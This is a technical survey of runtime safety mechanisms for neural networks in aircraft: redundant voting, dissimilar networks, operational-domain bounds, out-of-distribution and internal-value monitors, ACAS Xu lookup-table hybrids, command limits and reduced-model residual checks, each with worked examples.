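The design has three cameras, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each feeds its own perception unit, which contains a filter that blocks unusual images and a neural network that estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading angle. A flight management system receives all three pairs of estimates and decides on a correction, which the autopilot carries out. The team assumed the system needs DAL A, because losing the steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic.

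The design uses three units because a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image, and nothing inside the unit can reveal the error, so another component has to catch it. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The study does not define "disagree", so the following test of the rule uses a tolerance of 1 metre. The aircraft is exactly on the centreline, and the last column shows what a middle-value voter would produce.

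| Case | Estimated distance from the centreline | Alarm | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit wrong | 0.1, 0.3 and 6.0 m | No | 0.3 m |
| Two wrong and agreeing | 0.1, 6.0 and 6.2 m | No | 6.0 m |
| All wrong alike | 5.9, 6.0 and 6.2 m | No | 6.0 m |
| All different | 0.1, 3.0 and 6.0 m | After ten cycles | 3.0 m |

If one unit is wrong, no alarm is needed as long as the flight management system ignores the outlier. If the system averages the three values instead, it places the aircraft 2.1 metres off the centreline. Paul and colleagues don't say how the system should combine the values. If two or three units are wrong in the same way, as they would be if they had learned the same error, the aircraft steers 6 metres to one side and no alarm sounds.

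The rule detects only the last case, and sometimes misses it. If two of three erratic units fall within the tolerance in one cycle out of ten, any given run of ten cycles has only a 35% chance of passing without such a coincidence, and each coincidence restarts the count. The study also doesn't specify the length of a cycle. The delay is one second at ten cycles a second, but ten seconds at one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the study's images. An aircraft rolling at 50 metres a second with its heading off by two degrees drifts 1.7 metres sideways in one second and about 17 metres in ten, which is most of the way from the centreline to the edge of a 45-metre runway.

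The wording could also mean that any disagreement among the three triggers the alarm. The alarm would then also cover the first two cases, but a single faulty unit could shut the function down. The team's hazard assessment rates the loss of all steering data as catastrophic, the same as misleading data. A human can override the autopilot in one of the team's two scenarios, but the other has no human, so the alarm is useful there only if something else can steer.

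A table in the study shows how easily networks can fail together. It covers four networks, each trained on images from one lighting condition, and a fifth trained on all of them. Its values are average squared errors, so lower is better. They combine metres and degrees, so they can't be converted into a distance.

| Training images | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
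| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Networks that learned from different images can still fail at the same time. If the three units ran the morning, afternoon and overcast networks, all three would work reasonably well in daylight, but at night their errors would be 20 to 70 times as large as in the conditions they learned from. The table doesn't show whether they err in the same direction. If they do, the aircraft follows a wrong estimate without an alarm. Otherwise, it loses its steering data.

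Paul and colleagues were studying how to structure a safety argument for a neural network. They used redundancy as a "simple notional example" of how to catch a wrong output and did not test voting. They based the study on the network that learned from all conditions and don't mention using different networks in the three units. All the images came from one simulated camera on the right wing, so the study provides no evidence about how often three cameras would disagree. Their argument requires some component to deal with each failure condition they identify, but the ten-cycle rule doesn't deal with two units being wrong together.

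### A sign classifier with two dissimilar networks

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built two deliberately different networks. The system reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera and could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. That use requires DAL C.

| | First network | Second network |
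|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, finds and names signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, proposes locations first and then classifies them |
| Layers in the backbone | 19 | 50 |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different processors. The safety monitor, a conventional program, compares the networks' outputs. It passes on the first network's output if both networks identify the same sign and their bounding boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

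Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 20 high, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 400 of 1,200 pixels, a ratio of 0.33. This pair would just pass, because the team set the minimum at 0.32. They set it this low to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. This is reasonable for a sign reader, since the name of the sign matters more than its exact outline. A runway finder would need a much higher minimum, because it calculates the aircraft's position from the outline.

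With this arrangement, the team argues, each network needs only DAL D for the whole system to reach DAL C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) counts runway sign classification among the few applications that have shown compatibility with conventional assurance up to DAL C. The automotive standard ISO 26262 is stricter. According to Werling and colleagues, it allows a lower integrity level for a channel only if that channel meets the safety requirement by itself. A neural network with a known rate of misses can't do that, so BMW had to develop all three of its channels to the original level.

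The argument depends on how often both networks misread the same sign in the same way, but Dmitriev and colleagues don't report this. The two sets of images are separate, but both follow the same list of requirements, which covers three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. The list omits night, and any such gap affects both networks.

### When different answers are both safe

So far, every disagreement has meant that somebody was wrong. Decisions are different because several of them can be right.

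Suppose a hill lies ahead of the cargo aircraft, and three path generators each find a safe way past it. The first path passes 300 metres to the left and the second 300 metres to the right, both at the current altitude. The third continues straight ahead but climbs 200 metres.

| | Sideways | Upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Path A | 300 m left | 0 m |
| Path B | 300 m right | 0 m |
| Path C | 0 m | 200 m |
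| Average | 0 m | 67 m |
| Middle value of each column | 0 m | 0 m |

The average path goes straight towards the hill with a third of the climb it needs. Middle-value selection protects well against a single bad measurement, but here it does even worse than averaging, because its path goes straight into the hill at the present height. All three channels are working correctly, and only the voter's path is dangerous. A voter that requires two paths to match avoids the collision but produces no output. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, gives a similar example of a car whose three channels output a left turn, a right turn and a straight path.

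Choosing one complete path avoids the mixture, but the system also has to stick to its choice. If two channels favour the left and the right about equally, small changes in the wind estimate could make the system switch sides from one second to the next, and the aircraft would keep heading for the hill even though both plans are good. A designer can require a clear advantage before the system changes sides, or forbid a change once the turn has begun.

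### Four ways to handle disagreement

One remedy is to vote on which action to take before working out the details. In the BMW, the radar, camera and lidar channels each check whether an obstacle has come within a safe distance. If at least two find that one has, the car brakes, overriding the software that normally drives it, so no single channel can cause or prevent an emergency stop. This works because braking is the right response to almost any obstacle on a motorway. Three channels can similarly decide by majority whether an aircraft on approach should continue or go around. Near the hill, however, all three could agree that the aircraft must leave its present path but each choose a different direction. Even if a majority chose left, the path itself would have to come from one channel, and the vote would not have checked whether that path clears the trees.

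Designers can also *rank the channels by assurance* and follow the highest-ranked one that is working. This always produces an answer and never mixes paths from different channels. But when the top channel gives a wrong output with high confidence, the lower channels have no effect unless something can reject that output. In Mobileye's version, a guardian accepts or rejects the primary channel's proposal, and a fallback channel takes over after a rejection.

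If each of these three is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the aircraft follows a bad path in three situations:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its path: p².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its path, and the fallback is wrong too: p²(1 − p).
- The guardian rejects a good path and the fallback is wrong: p²(1 − p).

The total is 3p² − 2p³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote, although no component has to compare two paths. Both results assume independence.

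Another option is to let *a checker accept any safe answer*. The checker tests each path against the terrain, the traffic and the aircraft's limits, whether or not the channels agree. In the example, all three paths would pass, and the aircraft could follow the one from the preferred channel. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes such a system for driving. It tries behaviours in order of preference, and if none passes the check, it continues the last accepted manoeuvre, then tries a prepared fail-safe path and finally makes an emergency stop. In a simulator, the car avoided collisions even when one component issued unsafe commands, though the researchers had designed all the scenarios by hand. *The Safety Shell* (2023) instead scores several complete driving channels for risk and preference at every step, and holds back a basic escape manoeuvre until the last moment at which it would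 still work. Both systems depend on the checker having accurate information about where the obstacles are, so a checker that uses the same wrong position as the path generators will approve a path into the hill.

The mildest remedy is to *treat disagreement only as a warning*. A pilotless aircraft could respond to the warning by slowing down, keeping further from obstacles or alerting a remote operator. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that went a little further and stopped performing the function when their programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing, because the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

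Warning the operator when functions disagree works well for measurements but badly for paths, because two different paths can both be safe. Suppose two healthy path generators choose different sides of an obstacle in 10% of encounters, while each produces an unsafe path in 0.1%. Unsafe paths then occur in at most 0.2% of encounters, so about 98% of the warnings are false. An operator who receives fifty warnings for each real problem will probably start ignoring them.

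| Remedy | Three safe but different paths | Two channels share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the choice first | No majority | The wrong choice wins |
| Rank the channels | Takes the highest-ranked path | Follows the error if the top channel has it |
| Accept any safe path | Takes a path that passes | Rejects both, unless the checker shares the error |
| Warn only | False alarm | Warns if a third channel differs, but the error may keep steering |

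The checker is the best of the four for paths because it is the only one that tests whether a path is safe. Voting is still useful for the position estimate that the checker relies on, and for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to go around.

### Whether to pay for diversity

Diversity used to be expensive because N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made writing programs far cheaper (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). The saving is smaller for neural networks because someone still has to collect and label separate sets of images, and three networks need three times the computing power in flight.

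The strongest practical argument for voting is that it can reduce testing. Werling and colleagues imagine 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. If the misses are independent, a two-out-of-three vote has an estimated failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the finished car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. But if all three sensors shared a tenth of an average sensor's misses, the failure probability would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly twenty times higher. Werling and colleagues treat independence only as a first approximation, and model the shared causes of misses separately before they estimate the risk.

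Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, object that nobody can show independence by experiment at the rates that matter most. To show that two channels fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need the same three billion failure-free hours of testing that they hoped to avoid by using two channels. They can support more moderate claims. For example, if they test 30,000 independent images and find no joint error, they can be 95% confident that the joint error rate is below 10⁻⁴ per image. They have to repeat the measurement whenever they retrain either network. Using different suppliers does not replace this measurement, because companies train on overlapping public data and often start from the same models, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns.

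Money may be better spent on more varied training images for one network than on a second network that makes the same mistakes. In the GE study, the network trained on all four lighting conditions had a lower error at night than the network trained only on night images (15.7 against 21.6), and it stayed close to the best daytime results except under overcast skies.

For the runway finder, the evidence favours adding a different kind of sensor before adding a second network. A radio landing aid doesn't depend on light or the runway's appearance, so a mislabelled taxiway or low sun won't affect it, whereas a second network receives the same confusing image as the first. A second network is still worth having if engineers measure how often both networks fail together and limit their claims to what that measurement supports. It would not make the three daytime networks work after dark, when preventing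 the aircraft from landing is cheaper and more reliable than combining the networks' votes.

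## Domain bounds: limits on conditions, inputs and commands

A *domain bound* is a fixed limit on when the aircraft may use a decision function or act on its output, such as a rule against landing after dark. This rule protects the aircraft even when every channel would make the same mistake, because the monitor only has to detect that it is dark.

Designers can place such limits on the operating conditions, on the input and on the command:

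| Bound on | What the monitor measures | How designers set the limit | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Position, attitude, speed, weather, time of day | From the conditions that the training data cover | Satellite receiver, inertial sensors, clock, weather reports |
| Resemblance to training data | Properties of the input, such as an image's brightness | From the spread of those properties among training images | The camera itself |
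| Commands | Bank, speed, distance from the edge of the permitted area | From what the aircraft can safely fly and where it may go | Airspeed and attitude sensors, satellite receiver |

Range checks, which are part of the integrity checks, reject physically impossible values. Domain bounds also reject possible values that fall outside what the designers have prepared for.

### Limits on operating conditions

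For a camera that looks for a runway, much of the operational design domain is geometry. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use these limits for a runway detector:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees |
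| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 4 degrees either way |
| Roll | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| Pitch | 0 to 8 degrees nose down |
| Yaw | Up to 10 degrees either way |

Three kilometres from the runway, the aircraft must be between 115 and 199 metres high and within 210 metres of the centreline. The written domain also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, standard runway markings and an unobstructed view of the runway. The monitor in the experiment did not check these conditions, because the images came from a generator that supplies no data on weather or lighting.

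To check the geometry, the monitor needs the aircraft's position, which is also what the runway finder is meant to estimate. A satellite receiver can supply the position independently, and its error of a few metres hardly matters against a limit of 210 metres. If the monitor used the runway finder's own estimate instead, a position 52 metres to one side would pass the check. But if the satellite signal fails, which is when a camera is most useful, the monitor can no longer check whether the aircraft is inside the domain.

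The German Aerospace Center tested such limits in flight. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a drone that stood in for an air taxi and looked for people on its landing site with a downward-facing camera. They set the network's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, and made them narrower than the limits for the flight as a whole:

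| Parameter | Limits for the flight | Limits for the network | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | Satellite altitude minus the ground height on a terrain map |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | Flight controller |
| Camera angle | Up to 45° either way | Up to 10° either way | Flight controller's attitude estimate |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position |

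From higher than 50 metres, a person covers too few pixels. Fast flight can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes how people appear in it.

The team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and deliberately went outside the network's limits on some of them. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all the labelled images, 74% of the network's detections were real and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the limits, these figures rose to 96% and 87%, but the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, so staying within the limits is not enough to make a landing safe. The monitor only displayed its results to an operator on the ground, as the team had not yet connected it to the autopilot.

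### From a written domain to RTLola rules

A computer can't directly check a written phrase such as "flight altitude 20 to 50 metres". Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, convert the drone's domain into rules in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data:

1. An engineer enters the domain into a modelling tool as a tree, with branches for the environment, fixed objects and moving objects. Each parameter gets a lower and an upper limit, and optionally warning limits inside them.
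2. The tool exports the tree as a text file in YAML, a format that both people and programs can read.
3. An engineer matches each parameter to a column in the aircraft's data. The drone's autopilot writes dozens of log files, and its altitude is in a column named "alt".
4. A program turns each limit into a *trigger*, a condition that makes RTLola report a violation.

The altitude limits become four triggers:

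| Limit | Height above ground in the domain | RTLola rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 20 m | `trigger alt < 200.0` |
| Lower warning | 25 m | `trigger alt < 205.0` |
| Upper warning | 45 m | `trigger alt > 225.0` |
| Upper limit | 50 m | `trigger alt > 230.0` |

The numbers differ by 180 because the log records height above sea level. The log also uses millimetres, so someone has to convert the units. Without the conversion, a height of 210 metres would read as 210,000 and set off a permanent alarm, which an engineer would soon notice. A wrong offset is harder to spot, because with 200 in place of 180 the monitor would seem to work normally but let the drone fly between 40 and 70 metres above the ground. An offset of 180 is correct only over level ground, which is why the flight-test system used a terrain map.

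The team ran the rules on logs from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 that a script had steered outside its limits. RTLola reported violations in the recorded data, but the team did not measure how often the rules raise false alarms. Engineers can also use RTLola in flight, because it has a compiler that produces C++ or Rust code. An RTLola interpreter on board the drone checked its limits on altitude, speed and camera angle.

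Some conditions are easy to write down but hard to measure. "Light rain" must be defined by quantities a sensor can detect, such as drop size and rainfall rate. No single instrument can recognise an "urban environment". Torens and colleagues conclude that if no sensor can determine a condition, the aircraft can't safely use the network. The same applies if the sensor fails in flight.

### Resemblance to the training data

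Fog that no weather sensor reports may still show up in the image as low contrast. A monitor can therefore look for *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are unlike the examples in the training data. On the drone, Torens and colleagues calculated four properties of each image, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Property | Calculation | What a low value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey value divided by 255 | Underexposure |
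| Saturation | Average strength of the colours | Haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels where an edge filter gives at least 25 out of 255 | Blur |

An evenly grey image has an entropy of 0. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1/8, and one that uses all 256 grey values equally has an entropy of 1.

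To set the limits, engineers calculate each property for every training image, fit a smooth curve to the results and cut off the tails. If they cut off the lowest and highest 1% for each of the four properties, the monitor will reject up to 8% of images like those in the training set even when nothing is wrong.

Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. Suppose brightness and edges each have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and bright training images usually have many edges, with a correlation of 0.9. An image two standard deviations above average in both is ordinary. One that is two above in brightness and two below in edges is very strange, yet it passes the same separate limits. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account:

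d² = (x² − 2 · 0.9 · xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²).

It gives about 2.1 for the ordinary image and 8.9 for the strange one, so a limit of 4 would separate them.

For the last flight, the team covered the drone's lens with three layers of transparent tape. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, while no image from the flights within the network's limits fell below 0.1. A limit between those values would have caught every blurred image. This was an easy case because the blur was strong and the background was plain concrete. Even so, a monitor that checked only brightness, only saturation or only entropy would have missed the blur.

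### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output, and a familiar one doesn't always lead to a correct output. All four combinations can occur with the runway finder:

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An ordinary approach in clear weather | An ordinary approach in clear weather, but the network marks the taxiway |
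| Unfamiliar image | Light haze, but the network still finds the runway | Snow hides the runway and the network marks a road |

A monitor that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images will still accept a wrong output on a familiar image of a taxiway, and reject a correct output when haze makes the image unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs, because unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error.

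They tested this with a simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained objects the network had no label for, so its answer was bound to be wrong. Even with these sets, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred or brightened versions of familiar ones, or had been altered to fool the network. These shares depend on the mix of images in the test. If unfamiliar images are rarer in flight, the detector will miss a larger share of the errors, because a larger share will occur on familiar images.

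The point at which an input becomes "unfamiliar" is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. A monitor that rejected every image at the 80% step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The acceptable level of brightness depends on how accurate the particular network remains at that level, which can't be determined from the training images alone.

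### Monitors that read a network's internal values

Monitors can also look for signs of error inside the network. To build a *box monitor*, engineers record the numbers in one of the network's layers whenever the network gives a correct answer on a training image. They sort these records into groups. In each group, the lowest and highest values of each number define a box. In flight, the monitor rejects an answer if the layer's numbers fall outside every box. For example, if a layer had only two numbers and the monitor had one box, running from 0.2 to 0.9 for the first number and from 1.5 to 3.0 for the second, the monitor would accept 0.5 and 2.0 but reject 0.5 and 3.4.

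When fitting the boxes, engineers should leave out the training images that the network gets wrong, since these tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues did this, the monitor caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, and its precision, rounded to two decimal places, did not fall.

A network's internal values reflect only the differences it has learned to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A monitor that measured how far the internal values were from those of the training images scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so both produced similar values. Likewise, if a runway detector has learned to identify runways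 as long straight strips of asphalt, a taxiway may produce the same internal values as a runway.

A black-box monitor can use the network's confidence score, which is part of its output, instead of internal values. But Li and colleagues point out that this score indicates which of the known labels fits best, and a network can be very confident about an object that fits none of them. It can also be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous image.

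Monitors of internal values are also harder to assure. Engineers need access to the network and must rebuild the boxes each time they retrain it. An inspector can judge whether a 50-metre altitude limit is sensible, but a limit on one number in a hidden layer has no obvious connection to safety. Their advantage is that they respond to how the network processes an image, which checks on brightness or altitude cannot do.

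### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared all three approaches on a small YOLOv5 network that draws a box around the runway. They fine-tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box with an overlap ratio below 0.7. This overlap threshold is strict, since a box shifted sideways by 18% of its width fails.

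Their *condition monitor* checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits for the approach. The *input monitor* checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. Both could reject an image before the network ran. The *internal-value monitor* then checked the values in the network's last hidden layer against box-shaped bounds.

To score the monitors, they used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, in a simplified form that treats each image separately:

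- *Safety gain* is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer.
- *Residual hazard* is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer.
- *Availability cost* is the share of all images on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate of 20.2%. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

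| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Condition | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Internal-value | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Condition and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Condition and internal-value | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
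| Input and internal-value | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, leaving wrong answers on 10.5% of images. But they also rejected 39% of the correct answers, or 31.1% of images. The system accepted an answer for only 59.2% of images, and 17.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 20.2% without a monitor.

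Discarding images at random would also reduce the residual hazard, and about 20% of the discarded answers would be wrong. The condition and input monitors did hardly better than random discarding. The internal-value monitor was the most selective, and 38% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The condition monitor's limits still serve a purpose despite its poor score, because a network may happen to work outside its domain without anyone having shown that it does so reliably.

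The three separate safety gains add up to 0.127, but the combined gain was 0.097 because some errors triggered more than one monitor. Dario and colleagues describe the combined gains as nearly matching the sums and conclude that the monitors complement each other. This is somewhat generous, because the monitors overlapped slightly more than if they had caught errors independently, which would have given a combined gain of about 0.102. False rejections overlapped less than caught errors did. The combined availability cost was 83% of the sum of the separate costs (0.375), while the combined safety gain was 76% of the sum of the separate gains.

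Dario and colleagues acknowledge that availability this low is insufficient for a safety-critical system. Rejections would tend to come in long runs, because an aircraft that is outside its limits, or facing a scene of unusual brightness, usually stays that way for several seconds. If the rejections were evenly spread, the runway finder could work with six of its ten images each second.

### What the monitors miss in damaged images

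In a second experiment, the team added noise, fog, excess brightness or one of two kinds of blur to the same 2,212 images, each at three levels. The condition monitor can't detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stay the same. The table gives the other two monitors' results for some of these cases, recalculated as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers.

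| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Internal-value monitor: errors caught | Internal-value monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Moderate fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
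| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |

Under heavy noise, the input monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which is sensible when 82% of the network's answers are wrong. In moderate fog, the network was right on 74% of images, but the monitor discarded most of those correct answers too.

Moderate frosted blur is more dangerous because it nearly doubled the network's error rate but changed the four image properties so little that the input monitor caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor also rejected 22% of the correct answers, so the answers it accepted were slightly less reliable than the unmonitored network's. The monitor measures properties of the whole image, but the network's errors depend on whether it can still detect the runway.

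Under heavy noise, the internal-value monitor rejected 46% of the correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network, so the same disturbances affect it. Another likely cause is that it examines only the runways the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when noise makes the network miss the runway. The team recommends filtering out clearly damaged images first and using internal values for the rest. This would not have solved the problem of moderate frosted blur, where the two monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

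### ACAS Xu: a network with tables for the exceptions

Engineers can set a much stronger bound when they know the correct output for every input in advance, as they do for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each combination of distance, angles, speeds and time to the closest approach, and stored the results in tables. The horizontal part has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

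The tables need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes. A neural network can reproduce most of the advice in far less memory, but it makes mistakes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that five such networks were much less accurate in encounters that call for a turn than in those that don't. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still make errors in the situations the system is meant to handle.

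Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that uses the network only where it agrees with the tables:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes, using the values listed in the tables as the edges.
2. For each box, verification software works out every piece of advice the network could give anywhere inside it and checks that the tables allow it.
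3. If the software can't confirm this, the engineers store the table entries for that box.
4. In flight, a simple program checks whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. If it does, the aircraft uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

The demonstration covered one pair of aircraft speeds, which left 304,000 boxes to check. The stored exceptions took at most 162 kilobytes, compared with at least 122 megabytes for the networks.

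*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a newer version from the German Aerospace Center that runs the network on every entry in the tables and stores the entries it gets wrong. The system for turns agreed with its tables on 99.65% of about 2.2 million entries, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions. The system for climbs and descents agreed on 97.77% of about 36 million, leaving roughly 800,000. Including the exceptions, the system for turns needs about 5 megabytes and the system for climbs and descents about 223 megabytes.

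The newer guarantee holds only for the listed entries, and the system uses the nearest entry for any encounter that falls between them. The tables for turns list 41 bearings around the full circle, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. The system may then use advice meant for an aircraft up to 4.5 degrees from the real one, which is about 236 metres to one side at a distance of three kilometres. The original tables instead blend the values of neighbouring entries, and Damour and colleagues' proofs cover whole boxes of inputs. The newer tables are also simplified, with both aircraft always flying at 200 feet a second. One part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 here.

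Both designs guarantee only that the advice matches the tables. If the tables contain a mistake, or the aircraft has the wrong position for the intruder, the hybrid will give the same bad advice as the tables. Engineers cannot build such a hybrid for the runway finder, because nobody can list the correct answer for every image. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

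### Limits on commands

A limit on commands can still restrict how the aircraft responds when a wrong output passes the other checks. Designers derive these limits from the aircraft's performance and the rules of the flight, so they don't depend on how the network works and remain valid after retraining. Under the runtime-assurance standard ASTM F3269, such limits determine when to switch away from a complex function, but according to Torens and colleagues, designers must choose the values themselves.

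A limit on bank angle protects against a stall, because an aircraft in a level turn needs more lift. If it stalls at speed V in straight flight, it stalls at V/√(cos φ) in a level turn with bank angle φ. To stay at least 20% above the stall speed, an aircraft flying at speed v must satisfy

cos φ ≥ (1.2 V/v)².

If the cargo aircraft stalls at 30 metres a second, it may bank by up to 59 degrees at 50 metres a second, 36 degrees at 40 and 19 degrees at 37. A fixed limit would be too strict at high speed or unsafe at low speed, so the monitor needs a reliable airspeed sensor.

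The monitor can either reject an excessive command or reduce it to the limit. Reducing it can create a new danger. At 50 metres a second, cutting the bank angle from 45 to 30 degrees widens the turn radius from 255 to 441 metres. If the path generator planned the tighter turn to avoid a hill, the aircraft may then hit the hill. It is safer to reject the whole path, or to give the path generator the monitor's limits from the start.

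Some limits concern the order of commands. ACAS X, for example, rules out advice to climb immediately after advice to descend strongly.

A *geofence* limits where the aircraft may fly. A monitor on the German drone tracked which of the four zones the drone was in during each phase of the mission and checked whether it stayed inside a "tube" around its planned route. A timer checked its progress from one waypoint to the next. The drone stayed in the tube until the end of the mission, but it reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last one. A check on position alone would not have revealed these two problems.

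An alarm at the fence comes too late for an aircraft that can't stop. The cargo aircraft, flying straight at the fence at 50 metres a second, needs 441 metres to turn parallel to it with 30 degrees of bank, plus 100 metres if the system takes two seconds to react. A fixed warning line would therefore have to be at least 541 metres inside the fence, even though an aircraft flying alongside the fence needs much less room. A monitor that predicts the aircraft's path can allow for this difference.

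Command limits work best against large errors. A one-degree change in heading puts the aircraft 52 metres to one side after three kilometres, yet the turn stays well within any reasonable limit on bank or speed. A tube around the approach would catch this error only if it extended less than 52 metres to each side and the monitor got the aircraft's position from something other than the runway finder.

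## Reduced-model surveillance: comparing the function with a simpler prediction

A one-degree error in heading stays within any sensible fixed limit. To detect it, a monitor needs an estimate of the heading the aircraft should have at that moment. Designers can get such estimates from a *reduced model*, a simpler, separately built model of the decision function or of the aircraft. They use it in three ways:

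| Use | Input to the model | Prediction | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The function's own inputs, or other sensors | Roughly what the function should output | The real output differs too much |
| Predict the response | The command sent to the aircraft | How the aircraft or a control surface should move | The measured movement differs too much |
| Project the path | A proposed path, or the aircraft's present state | Where the aircraft will be over the next seconds | A predicted position breaks a limit |

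Most experience with reduced-model surveillance comes from conventional flight software. The comparison works the same way for a neural network, because the monitor doesn't use the function's internal computations.

### Residuals and thresholds

The runway finder's sideways position can illustrate the first use. Inertial sensors measure the aircraft's sideways speed without the camera. The monitor takes the position that the runway finder gave a few seconds ago and adds the distance the aircraft has moved since then. The *residual* r is the difference between the finder's present output y and this prediction ŷ:

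r = y − ŷ.

The residual is rarely zero, even when everything works, because the model is imperfect and the measurements are noisy. If f is the effect of a fault and e is the combined model error and noise, then

r = f + e, with |e| ≤ D,

where D is the largest error that engineers expect in healthy operation. A monitor that raises an alarm when |r| > D never gives a false alarm, as long as D is correct. But e can partly cancel a fault. In the worst case the residual is only |f| − D, so an alarm is certain only if |f| > 2D. A smaller fault may or may not cause one, depending on the error at that moment.

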